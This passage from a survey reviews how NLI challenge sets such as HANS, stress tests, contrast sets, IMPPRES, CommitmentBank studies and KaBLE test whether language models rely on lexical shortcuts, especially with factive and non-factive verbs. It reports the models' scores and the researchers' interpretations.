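Some shortcuts need both sentences, so no partial-input baseline can find them. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model might therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words match. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a challenge set called HANS to test for three versions of this rule:

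- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. The rule wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. The rule wrongly infers "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

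The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the lexical overlap rule. Training on MultiNLI favors learning these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training items that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model can handle those 133 by adding a rule about negation and keeping the overlap rule for everything else.

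McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 items from templates. For each rule, they wrote five templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then filled each template with words 1,000 times. One subsequence template has the form "The N₁ P the N₂ V", where N₁ and N₂ are nouns, P is a preposition and V is a verb. It produces premises such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", paired with the hypothesis "The actor ran".

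They also tried to keep a model from failing or succeeding for an unrelated reason. The nouns and verbs fit together in any combination, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, like "The book read the student". Every verb whose grammar mattered appeared at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each relevant construction. Items for a broader rule never fell under a narrower one, so the scores for the three rules are separate.

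McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN uses each sentence's grammatical structure. BERT had already been trained on a large amount of other text. HANS has only two labels, so answers of "neutral" and "contradiction" both counted as "not entailed". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap, rule right | Subsequence, rule right | Constituent, rule right | Overlap, rule wrong | Subsequence, rule wrong | Constituent, rule wrong |
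|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

A model that chose at random among the three NLI answers would be right about two thirds of the time on examples where the rule fails. Scores near zero are therefore much stronger evidence of a shortcut than poor scores are. A model that answered "entailment" to everything would get the same results on HANS, but it couldn't score 84% on MultiNLI.

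BERT's few successes were uneven. It correctly rejected the inference from "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" to "The presidents saw the tourists" in 39% of such items, but it never rejected an inference when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the necessary grammatical knowledge, because other work had found that it was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They suspect that training on MultiNLI did too little to make BERT use this information.

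Two of the 30 sentence types in HANS involve verbs that report what someone remembers, says or believes. BERT got 99% right for premises such as "The president remembered that the actors performed", which entail that the actors performed. It got only 22% right for premises such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", which leave open whether the lawyer saw the banker. If HANS had contained only the first type, BERT would have appeared to understand "remember" almost perfectly.

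People found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their errors differed from the models'. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS, and 95 crowd workers averaged 76%. McCoy and colleagues had excluded 105 other workers for failing simple control items, so inattention was probably not the main reason for the lower score. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailed" (75%) or "not entailed" (77%), which would not happen if they relied on lexical overlap.

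### Editing existing items

Researchers can also make test items by slightly changing existing ones instead of building sentences from templates. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from the SNLI training set and replaced one word or short phrase to make each hypothesis. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which counts as a contradiction because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event. ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6% on the new items, and DA's fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. Glockner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 94.1%.

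ESIM's accuracy rose from 40.2% on word pairs that had never appeared together in a training contradiction to 98.5% on pairs that had done so at least 100 times. This suggests that it had learned many separate facts about words and generalised little beyond them. The total scores are harder to interpret, because 7,164 of the 8,193 items are contradictions. Always answering "contradiction" would score 87%, more than any model Glockner and colleagues tested. They warn against using the set as a main test for this reason.

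Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, examined the mistakes of a strong MultiNLI model and wrote programs to produce more items of the kinds it got wrong. For one test, they added "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which lowers the share of its words that also appear in the premise without changing the answer. The model's score dropped from 74.2% to 47.2%. When they added "and false is not true" instead, it dropped to 39.5%.

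The second test was meant to catch models that treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. But Naik and colleagues found no increase in wrong "contradiction" answers. The models answered "neutral" more often, probably because the extra words reduced the word overlap. A low score on a challenge set therefore doesn't show that a model uses the shortcut the set was made for. Researchers also have to check that its wrong answers are the ones the shortcut would give.

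Experts build contrast sets by editing test items by hand, usually so that the right answer changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made them for ten datasets. None was a standard NLI collection, but the method would work for one. In a dataset about the order of events, they changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Most edits took one to three minutes. When an edit changes the answer, any cue in the unchanged text points to the wrong one. Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing edits because a particular model fails on them, since the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

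A BERT model classified 93.8% of the original test film reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly, while people scored about 94% on both. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. Consistency on the reviews was 77.8%, close to the product of the two accuracies (79%), so it adds little information beyond them.

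Consistency was more informative for a program that analyses grammar. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase after "talks" describes the demanding, but in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", it describes the talks. The program got 64.7% of the original phrases and 46.0% of the edited ones right. If its errors were independent, it would have got both versions right about 30% of the time, but its consistency was only 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program mostly relied on a fixed preference for one of these readings, so it usually got one version right and the other wrong. A model following the rule "know means yes" would do the same on items where the edit keeps "know" but changes the answer.

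### Training a model on the challenge set

When a model fails a challenge set, either its training data gave it too little evidence to learn from or the model can't learn the ability. Training it further on similar items can help separate these explanations. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like items to the MultiNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on HANS after rounding, and their MultiNLI scores rose slightly. DA still got only 26% on the lexical overlap items whose correct label is non-entailment. It ignores word order, so it can't tell "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor" however much data it is trained on.

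A perfect score after such training might only mean that BERT had memorised the 30 sentence types. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training with some types left out and tested BERT on those. For each row of the table below, they left out both the type on which the rule is right and the matching type on which it is wrong. The numbers are BERT's accuracy, in per cent, before and after the extra training.

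| Types left out | Rule right, before | Rule right, after | Rule wrong, before | Rule wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably" | 100 | 96 | 8 | 84 |
| Phrases such as "behind the manager", with word overlap | 100 | 100 | 25 | 97 |
| Clauses after verbs such as "remembered" and "said" | 99 | 43 | 22 | 98 |
| Clauses after words such as "because" and "unless" | 100 | 3 | 50 | 100 |

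BERT generalised well to the adverbs and the phrases. On the clauses after "because" and "unless", it went from accepting most of them to rejecting nearly all of them. The result for the verbs was similar but less extreme. If researchers had tested only "said" and similar verbs, the rise from 22% to 98% would have suggested that the problem was fixed, even though BERT had become much worse on "remembered".

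Extra training can replace one shortcut with another, as results on passive sentences show. When the extra training included only passives whose right answer was "entailed", BERT got every "not entailed" passive wrong, and when it included only "not entailed" passives, BERT got every "entailed" one wrong. But some of what BERT learned carried over to sentences unlike those in HANS. On short comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", with the two animals swapped in the hypothesis, its score on cases where word overlap misleads rose from 28% to 73%. On longer comparisons, it rose only from 26% to 33%.

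Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this approach into a general diagnostic. They take a model trained on the original data, fine-tune it on a small number of challenge items, and test it on both sets. If its challenge score rises to match its original score, and the original score holds, the original data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is more likely in the model. If the original score falls, the two sets conflict, for instance because a word signals different answers in each.

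Liu and colleagues applied the method to five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests. On the tests that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true", 100 examples let ESIM close more than 90% of the gap. Training on misspelled words hardly helped, even with a version of ESIM that also took individual letters as input. On a test of reasoning about quantities, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but the MultiNLI score fell substantially. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on this test. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those items were neutral.

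Even when a model closes the gap on a challenge set without losing its original score, it may have learned only to ignore a particular phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained a different network, adding a copy of every training item with a distracting phrase in it. The network's score on items ending in "and false is not true" rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its normal MultiNLI score. But when the ending was "green is not red", it scored only 49.0%. The inoculation method therefore needs a further test with new wording before anyone concludes that the model has learned the ability being tested.

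The result can also depend on chance during training. Weber and others (2018), cited by McCoy and colleagues, found that networks with the same architecture generalised differently when they started from different random values. If one trained copy fails HANS, another may pass, so it is safer to train and test several.

### Removing words from the test

These early studies trained models on the task they were testing. Researchers now usually give a large language model instructions instead, and its training data may include web pages containing old benchmarks. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) asked whether such models still answer NLI items correctly after the items lose information that people need to answer them. For example, they removed all the nouns or all the verbs, or shuffled the words. A model that still does well might have memorised the items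 during training, or it might use cues that remain in the altered text.

Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps,

R = 100 × (s_damaged − c) / (s_intact − c),

where s is the score and c is the score from guessing. RoBERTa, after training on MultiNLI, fell from 87.8% to 72.8% when the nouns were missing. Guessing gives 33.3%, so R is 72. The table shows the results for eight large language models, with the three rounds of ANLI averaged.

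| Model | MultiNLI, intact (%) | R without nouns | ANLI, intact (%) | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

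The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. The two sizes of OLMo 3 were almost equally robust on MultiNLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both datasets, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task.

For the first six models, R includes a correction for a tendency to favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score across all items before picking the highest, which raised R from 22 to 49. Removing the nouns had pushed the model towards one answer but left more information intact than the raw scores indicated. Unusual wording in a test of belief could have the same effect.

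Memorisation did not explain the difference between MultiNLI and ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched public text used to train an earlier version of OLMo. It contained passages from 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MultiNLI's. They then compared the items whose premises they had found against the other items, for four models and several kinds of damage. In 73 of 80 comparisons they found no clear difference in robustness. In the other seven, sometimes one group was more robust and sometimes the other.

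They also wrote new items from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other language models supplied most of the hypotheses. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, while others avoided known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the answers, which left 168 items in MultiNLI's style and 148 without the cues, plus 52 pairs of sentences from revised articles.

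With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). Seven of the models were also tested with only nouns and verbs remaining, which removed words like "not" and "never". The order then reversed, to 42–59% for the MultiNLI-style items and 62–74% for the others, as one would expect if the models use cues in such small words. The evidence is limited because a single volunteer checked most of the items, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the hypotheses without cues were also longer.

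The models scored 93–98% on intact items without the known cues, so they could draw the inferences without them. A model that can use a cue to answer a damaged item may not rely on that cue when it has the whole sentence. Robustness to missing words is therefore evidence of neither understanding nor memorisation, and mostly reflects how many cues a benchmark contains.

A model can also keep its score without the full input because it learned the answer in training. On yes-or-no questions about medicine, five of the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the passages that contained the evidence. The same could happen with "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" when p is a well-known fact, in which case a correct answer would not show how the model handles "believe".

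### Shortcuts that nobody tested

Like paired scoring, a challenge set can't rule out every shortcut, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge for contrast sets. A model that answered "entailed" after "remembered" and "not entailed" after "said", regardless of the rest of the sentence, would do well on both of the HANS sentence types that contain these verbs. Its high score would correctly show that it doesn't rely on word overlap there, but it would have achieved that score with a lexical heuristic instead.

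Once a challenge set is public, developers can train on it, as McCoy and colleagues did deliberately. A later model's perfect score on HANS might reflect a better grasp of sentence structure or training on the set's 30 templates. New sentence types can help tell these apart if the model hasn't seen them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis are keeping their new items private until publication, after which anyone can train on them.

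## Inference tests built on factive and non-factive verbs

HANS has only two sentence types with attitude verbs, and a model could pass both with a rule about the verb alone. Other researchers have built whole tests around such verbs, in which they give a model a sentence such as "He does not know that the answer is 5" and ask whether the answer is 5. Linguists call a context veridical if it lets a reader infer that the embedded claim is true. The surrounding text varies, so someone has to decide the right answer each time.

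### Asking readers instead of consulting a list

Linguists often summarise what a verb implies in a two-part signature, with one symbol for plain sentences and one for negated ones. "Know that" is +/+ because both the plain and the negated sentence imply that the embedded claim is true. "Manage to" is +/− because someone who managed to pass did pass, and someone who did not manage to pass did not. "Refuse to" is −/◦, where ◦ means that the sentence leaves the matter open. A woman who refused to dance did not dance, but one who did not refuse may or may not have danced. "Hope to" is ◦/◦.

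Ross and Pavlick's *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?* (2019) compares these signatures with the judgements of ordinary readers. They took 1,498 sentences from MultiNLI, covering 137 verb constructions, and made a negated copy of each. They then paired every sentence with its embedded claim as the hypothesis. Three crowd workers rated each pair from −2 (the claim is definitely not true) to 2 (definitely true), without any guidance on how much common sense to use. Each worker's ratings correlated fairly well with the average of the other two (0.78 for plain sentences and 0.74 for negated ones).

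Averaged over sentences, most verbs behaved as their signatures predict. But people often drew conclusions from verbs whose signatures leave the matter open. They rated the claim that the GAO, an American government auditor, is unwilling to compromise at 1.7 given "The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise" and at −1.0 given the negated sentence. Ross and Pavlick call this a veridicality bias, but the inference is reasonable because an agency that indicates it is unwilling usually is.

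The same verb could also get different ratings in different sentences. "Everyone does not know that the CPI is the most accurate" got 1.7, the same as the version without "not", while "I do not know that I was born to succeed" got only 0.3. The speaker in the second sentence is in the same position as General McNeill, who did not know that Mullah Omar was alive.

The eight signature classes explained only about 11% of the variation in ratings, and Ross and Pavlick conclude that readers rely heavily on context. However, they mention in a footnote that the individual verb explained about 72%. Fitting 137 separate values to so few sentences inflates this number, but probably not by much. A model that had learned only a typical rating for each verb would therefore rate these sentences much as people do.

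Such a model would do worse on the CommitmentBank, a collection of 1,200 passages from the *Wall Street Journal*, British fiction and recorded conversations. Each passage ends with a sentence that embeds a claim under negation, a question, a conditional or a word such as "perhaps". At least eight people rated how committed the speaker was to the claim, from −3 (certain it is false) to 3 (certain it is true). In *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2019) turned the collection into an NLI test, with the passage as the premise and the embedded claim as the hypothesis.

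These passages show why a fixed list of verbs makes a poor answer key. In one, a narrator who has just said that he isn't human remarks, "Maybe they really thought I was Franz Kafka." Under such a list, "thought" would leave open whether he is Kafka, but he plainly isn't. In another, analysts say that a deal "doesn't suggest Japan is opening up to more foreign takeovers", and readers took this to mean that Japan isn't. "I don't think that p" and "does not believe that p" also usually convey that p is false. If "can't tell" were the only accepted answer in these cases, a model would lose marks for interpreting the passages correctly.

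Readers do not always agree, though. Of the 1,200 passages described in *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021), Jiang and de Marneffe kept only the 556 for which at least 80% of the ratings supported the same answer. In one disputed passage, Meg thinks that if she'd said Carolyn had borrowed a book from Clare, she would have been given the address. Asked whether Carolyn had borrowed the book, eight people answered 3, 3, 3, 2, 0, −3, −3 and −3. The average is close to zero, which suggests "can't tell", but only one person chose that answer.

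*Polish Natural Language Inference and Factivity* (2022) uses expert labels instead of such averages, arguing that a model should predict the real semantic relation between two sentences, not people's judgments of it. Expert labels are reasonable for testing knowledge of a linguistic rule. But for epistemic competence, it matters how ordinary readers understand the text, and experts can't settle what Meg's sentence conveys to people who read it in opposite ways. Dropping the disputed passages makes the answer key cleaner, but the score then covers fewer than half of the original passages.

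### What BERT did with the verbs

Ross and Pavlick trained BERT on MultiNLI, leaving out their test sentences, and compared its answers with the human ratings. It chose the right one of three answers for 34% of the plain sentences and 44% of the negated ones, which is not much better than guessing. But its scores put the sentences in roughly the same order as people's ratings did, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 respectively. BERT was also far too confident, with more than 99% confidence in nearly all its answers to plain sentences.

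BERT did best when the sentence implied that the claim was false. It got 93% of plain sentences with "refuse to" and "decline to" right, and 80% of those with "forget to" and "fail to". It did worst on plain sentences whose verbs don't settle whether the claim is true, scoring 11% for "attempt to" and 21% for the large group that includes "try to" and "hope to". On these, it defaulted to treating the claim as true, an exaggerated form of the human bias. With factive verbs such as "know that" and "realize that", it scored 62% on plain sentences but only 29% on negated ones, where a correct answer usually depends on projection.

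Ross and Pavlick moved verbs into other sentences to test whether BERT merely reacted to a verb's presence. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, to measure how far BERT's answers moved from its usual answers for that verb. When "forget to" or "fail to" became the main verb of a plain sentence, the divergence was only 0.04. When the same verb was placed in the embedded claim, the divergence was 1.36, and BERT answered much as it did for sentences in general. BERT was therefore sensitive to the verb's position, as it should be. It also largely ignored a verb in an ungrammatical position, as in "I tried that the department had acted illegally".

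The results were less reassuring for negated sentences, where BERT gave almost the same answers whether a verb such as "manage to" appeared in the embedded claim or the main clause. BERT evidently used some grammar, but a rule such as "answer 'false' after a main verb like 'refuse to'" would explain much of its success.

Jiang and de Marneffe wrote down a set of rules of this kind and scored them on the CommitmentBank:

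- A claim under a word such as "perhaps" or "might" is true.
- A claim after "I don't think", "I don't know" or "I don't believe" is false.
- A claim after a factive verb is true.
- Any other claim under negation is false.
- Everything else is left open.

These five rules got 81.2% of the test items right. BERT scored 77.6% after training on MultiNLI, 85.2% after training on the CommitmentBank and 91.2% after training on both, while people scored 98.9%. The hypotheses contained no obvious cues because they came from the passages themselves, but the premises contained some. About 80% of the contradictions in the training set came from recorded conversations, so "uh" and "I mean" were signs of a contradiction.

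The rules' mistakes are more informative than their total score. The best BERT model had an F1 score of 89.4 on the 203 items that the rules got right and 68.5 on the 47 that they got wrong. F1 combines the share of each class's items that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. One of the 47 items was the Kafka passage, where both the rules and BERT wrongly identified the narrator as Kafka. One would expect this gap in scores if BERT had learned something like the rules, but 47 items is a small sample, and those items may be harder for other reasons.

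### Triggers under negation, questions and conditionals

In natural passages, the verb, topic and grammar all vary at once. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) uses templates to control them. Its dataset, IMPPRES, includes eight sets of items on presupposition triggers, the words and constructions that create presuppositions. Many of these triggers are not attitude verbs. For example, the possessive in "Jo's cat yawned" presupposes that Jo has a cat. The templates also negate this sentence, turn it into a question, put it after "if" and present it as a possibility, and the presupposition remains every time. Each version comes with three hypotheses: that Jo has a cat (entailed), that Jo doesn't have a cat (contradicted) and that Amy has a cat (left open).

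A model that ignored "if" or "not" would give the right answer about Jo by accident. Jeretič and colleagues therefore added controls, such as asking whether "Did Jo's cat yawn?" entails that the cat yawned. They counted an answer as evidence of projection only if the model got the matching control right and drew the inference from the plain sentence.

BERT, again trained on MultiNLI, got every negation control right and most of the others. With plain sentences, its results depended almost entirely on the trigger. It always inferred that the cat exists from a possessive, and it did equally well with "only" and with sentences of the form "It was Jo who yawned", which presuppose that someone yawned. But it almost never inferred from "Both flowers that bloomed died" that exactly two flowers bloomed. Jeretič and colleagues suspect that the word "exactly" caused this failure, because writers of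 MultiNLI may have used it mostly in neutral hypotheses. If so, BERT was relying on a lexical heuristic, and the result doesn't show what it knew about "both".

On the items that passed the filter, BERT recognised at least 80% of projected presuppositions. It can't have learned this from many examples in MultiNLI. When three experts examined 200 of that dataset's pairs, two or more of them agreed on a presupposition in only eight. BERT more likely learned this from its earlier training on ordinary text.

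A bag-of-words model, which adds up numerical representations of the words and ignores their order, did surprisingly well. It got only 49.6% of MultiNLI right but recognised at least 90% of the projected presuppositions. That figure overstates its ability, because it did no better than chance on the controls, so the filter removed most of its answers. Still, Jeretič and colleagues offer a good explanation. A trigger generally has the same presupposition wherever it appears in a sentence, so noticing the trigger is enough. They did not design IMPPRES to include the exceptions, such as "Jo's cat can't have yawned, because Jo has no cat". A cruder rule that matches "cat" with "cat" does fail on the hypotheses about Amy, and no model was reliably better than chance on them.

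### The same claim after "realized" and "suspect"

A rule that treats every embedding verb alike must fail on a test that puts the same claim after both factive and non-factive verbs. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) built such a test in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. They started with inferences that people find trivial, such as from "A balloon hit a light post" to "Something hit a light post". Then they put the premise after one of 23 presupposition triggers, nearly all factive ("She realized that a balloon hit a light post"), or one of 23 non-factive expressions ("I suspect a balloon hit a light post"). The unchanged hypothesis still follows after "realized" but not after "suspect".

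The models had to classify the second text as true, false or neutral given the first. The table shows how often they answered "true" for inferences like the one about the balloon.

| Reader | Premise alone (%) | After a trigger (%) | After a non-factive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39 | 65 | 51 |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 53 | 72 | 57 |
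| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | 32 | 30 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 84 | 90 | 55 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

GPT-3.5 and the March version of ChatGPT correctly answered "true" more often after a trigger, but they also did so after a non-factive, when they should have answered "true" less often. Word overlap can't explain this, because the added words made the premise less similar to the hypothesis. The June version of GPT-4 would have scored perfectly on a test with only factive verbs. It was sometimes sensitive to the difference between triggers and non-factives. On inferences such as from "blue and purple pansies" to "pansies", its "true" answers fell from 71% after triggers to 44% after non-factives.

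Sentences with "allegedly" and similar adverbs are even better evidence of a lexical heuristic. "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" does not entail that they were inhabiting it. Neither does "The owner was aware that these persons were allegedly inhabiting the home", because the owner is aware only of an allegation. The March version of ChatGPT wrongly answered "true" to 80% of such items without a factive word such as "aware" and 87% with one. For the June version of GPT-4, the error rate rose from 61% to 70%. Factive words apparently pushed both models towards "true" even when an adverb such as "allegedly" qualified the claim.

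Basmov and colleagues also asked the March version of ChatGPT to think step by step. Its accuracy after non-factives rose from 40% to 99% on the balloon type of inference. But it answered "neutral" to 91% of the items with triggers and 90% of those with the premise alone, so it had mostly switched from one default answer to another. In a sample of 55 explanations, correct answers followed a wrong explanation as often as a right one.

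The design's great strength is that only the embedding words change, so a difference between the last two columns must come from those words. The answer key is also unusually secure, since people almost unanimously chose "neutral" after non-factives. Ross and Pavlick's raters accepted such claims much more readily, probably because they rated likelihood on a scale with no explicit "you can't tell" option. A model that answers "true" to "I think she planted pansies" may also be judging likelihood. But that can't justify a rate of 97%, because the non-factives included "hope" and "imagine".

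### Scores in 2025

More recent models do much better on factivity, at least with help. *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 4* (Cong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 Chinese competition in which models judged whether an embedded claim was true, false or uncertain. For example, "Bo came" is true given "Jo knows that Bo came", false given "Jo lies that Bo came" and uncertain given "Jo believes that Bo came". The organisers wrote 545 of the 1,988 test items and adapted the rest from a large collection of Chinese texts. Three doctoral students in linguistics set the gold answers by majority vote.

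The organisers' small baseline model, Qwen2-7B, scored 65.0% with a simple prompt and 90.7% after further training on the task. The winning entry used Gemini 2.5 Pro without further training and scored 94.0% overall. It got 97.8% of the invented sentences right and 92.6% of those from real texts, where context more often changes what a verb implies.

These scores show what a model can do with good instructions. The winning team asked Gemini to work out rules for different types of verb from labelled examples, then put those rules into the prompt. Of 21 teams, 12 tailored their prompts to the verb. In effect, they gave the model a verb list, which is sensible in a competition but makes the score weak evidence of what the model would infer unaided. The 92.6% on real texts is harder to get from a list alone. Cong and colleagues expect later models to match experts with much simpler prompts.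 Even with expert labels, they had to leave out 38 items with verbs meaning "pretend" because the right answers were disputable.

### Does Theo have a wife?

"If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" suggests to most people that Theo has a wife. Several theories of presupposition predict only the weaker inference that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem and have not agreed on a solution. The weaker reading is more natural in other sentences. A hearer of "If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" might conclude only that John has a wetsuit if he dives.

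Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, made about 8,500 test pairs from 900 such conditionals. The triggers were possessives and the word "again". Each pair had two gold answers, one based on human judgement ("entailed", for the original sentences) and one on the theories ("neutral"). RoBERTa and a similar model, DeBERTa, matched the human answer on all 900 original pairs and the theories' answer on none. However, the human answer was the same for all these pairs, so a model that always output "entailed" would have got the same result.

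The altered pairs are more revealing. "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" doesn't imply that Matt owns a wetsuit, so the right answer changes to "neutral". Without training on conditionals, the models got only 24–52% of such pairs right. After training on conditionals, all four models, including small versions of Llama and Gemma, got less than 4% of the altered pairs with "again" right. In one of these pairs, the premise is that Nadia will never watch *Titanic* again if she attends a conference, and the hypothesis is that she has watched *Star Wars*.

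To look for the reasons behind the answers, Azin and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output. It starts from a neutral input x′, moves gradually to the real input x, and adds up how sensitive the output F is to word i along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the neutral input to 1 at the real one. Azin and colleagues then divided the contribution of the trigger words by the average for all words. Although RoBERTa and DeBERTa both scored 99–100% on conditionals reworded with "and", "either … or" or "believes", the trigger contributed 11–17 times the average in RoBERTa and less than the average in DeBERTa. DeBERTa also did worse when the possessives changed, and got every altered pair of one type wrong.

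Even when the trigger contributes heavily to an answer, the model may not have reached that answer for a good reason. RoBERTa gave the trigger just as much weight when the trigger was no longer relevant to the hypothesis, and RoBERTa got most of those pairs wrong. Integrated gradients can show that "her wetsuit" affected the answer, but not whether the model identified whose wetsuit it was. The altered sentences are therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the integrated gradients, though only one annotator checked the sentences' labels.

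People's judgments about such sentences come in degrees. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 120 people read 90 conditionals and rated how likely the presupposition was to be true, from 0 to 7. They gave lower ratings when the "if" clause was irrelevant, as in "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit", especially for less common possessions. GPT-5 gave both this sentence and one about a scuba diver a 6. Its explanation mentioned the possessive and how common ownership is, but not whether diving made a difference. Azin and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on lexical cues.

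Across all the sentences, GPT-5's ratings had no significant correlation with people's. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B came closest, with a correlation of 0.38 when each item included a line of background. When another model graded the explanations against a checklist drawn from linguistic theory, the order reversed, with GPT-5 meeting 63% of the criteria and Qwen 39%. Azin and colleagues suggest that Qwen matches people through surface associations, but they acknowledge that larger models may simply be better at writing explanations.

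GPT-5's ratings can also be read as consistent with the account behind the experiment. On that account, a hearer who sees no connection between coffee and wetsuits should conclude that Sara has a wetsuit regardless, so irrelevant clauses should get higher ratings. GPT-5's average ratings did rise, from 5.4 for relevant clauses to 6.2 for irrelevant ones when background was included, while people's fell. People may have been estimating how many coffee drinkers own wetsuits, even though the speaker had already implied that Sara owns one. If so, GPT-5's ratings differed from theirs partly because GPT-5's reflected what the speaker had implied.

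## Direct questions about belief and knowledge: the KaBLE benchmark

Basmov and colleagues used invented events, so a model could learn only from the text whether anyone had planted pansies. KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation) uses claims that are true or false in the real world, such as claims about what causes rickets. A model usually already has information about these claims, so KaBLE can test how it responds when a person's stated belief conflicts with that information.

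Suzgun and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2024, with results for 15 models from families such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. A version with 24 models appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Other researchers were already debating whether GPT-4 had an advanced theory of mind, but Suzgun and colleagues thought such claims were hard to assess before anyone knew how models handled a sentence like "I believe that p", so they kept the questions simple. They also avoided well-known false-belief stories, which a model might have memorised.

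### One claim, thirteen questions

Suzgun and colleagues collected 50 facts in each of ten fields, including law, medicine and linguistics, from sources such as Britannica and NASA. They then altered each fact to make a false claim. For example, they changed the country where QR codes were invented from Japan to the UK. Two of them independently checked that each altered claim was false. This gave them 1,000 seed sentences, half true and half false.

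Most of the false claims closely resemble the true ones, but a false claim and its true version are not always a minimal pair. One false version changes all three years in which Canada, Australia and New Zealand adopted the dollar. Another replaces the prisoner-of-war camp where Wittgenstein drafted his *Tractatus* with "the Austrian city of Malatzia". The unfamiliar place name alone might make a model less likely to accept that sentence.

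Each seed sentence goes into 13 templates, which makes 13,000 questions. The model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The table shows which answers count as correct, where p is the seed sentence.

| Text and question | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true that p? | Yes | No or undeterminable |
| p. Is it true that p? | Yes | Not scored |
| I know that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | Not scored |
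| I believe that p. Is it true that p? | Yes | No or undeterminable |
| I believe that p. Do I believe that p? | Yes | Yes |
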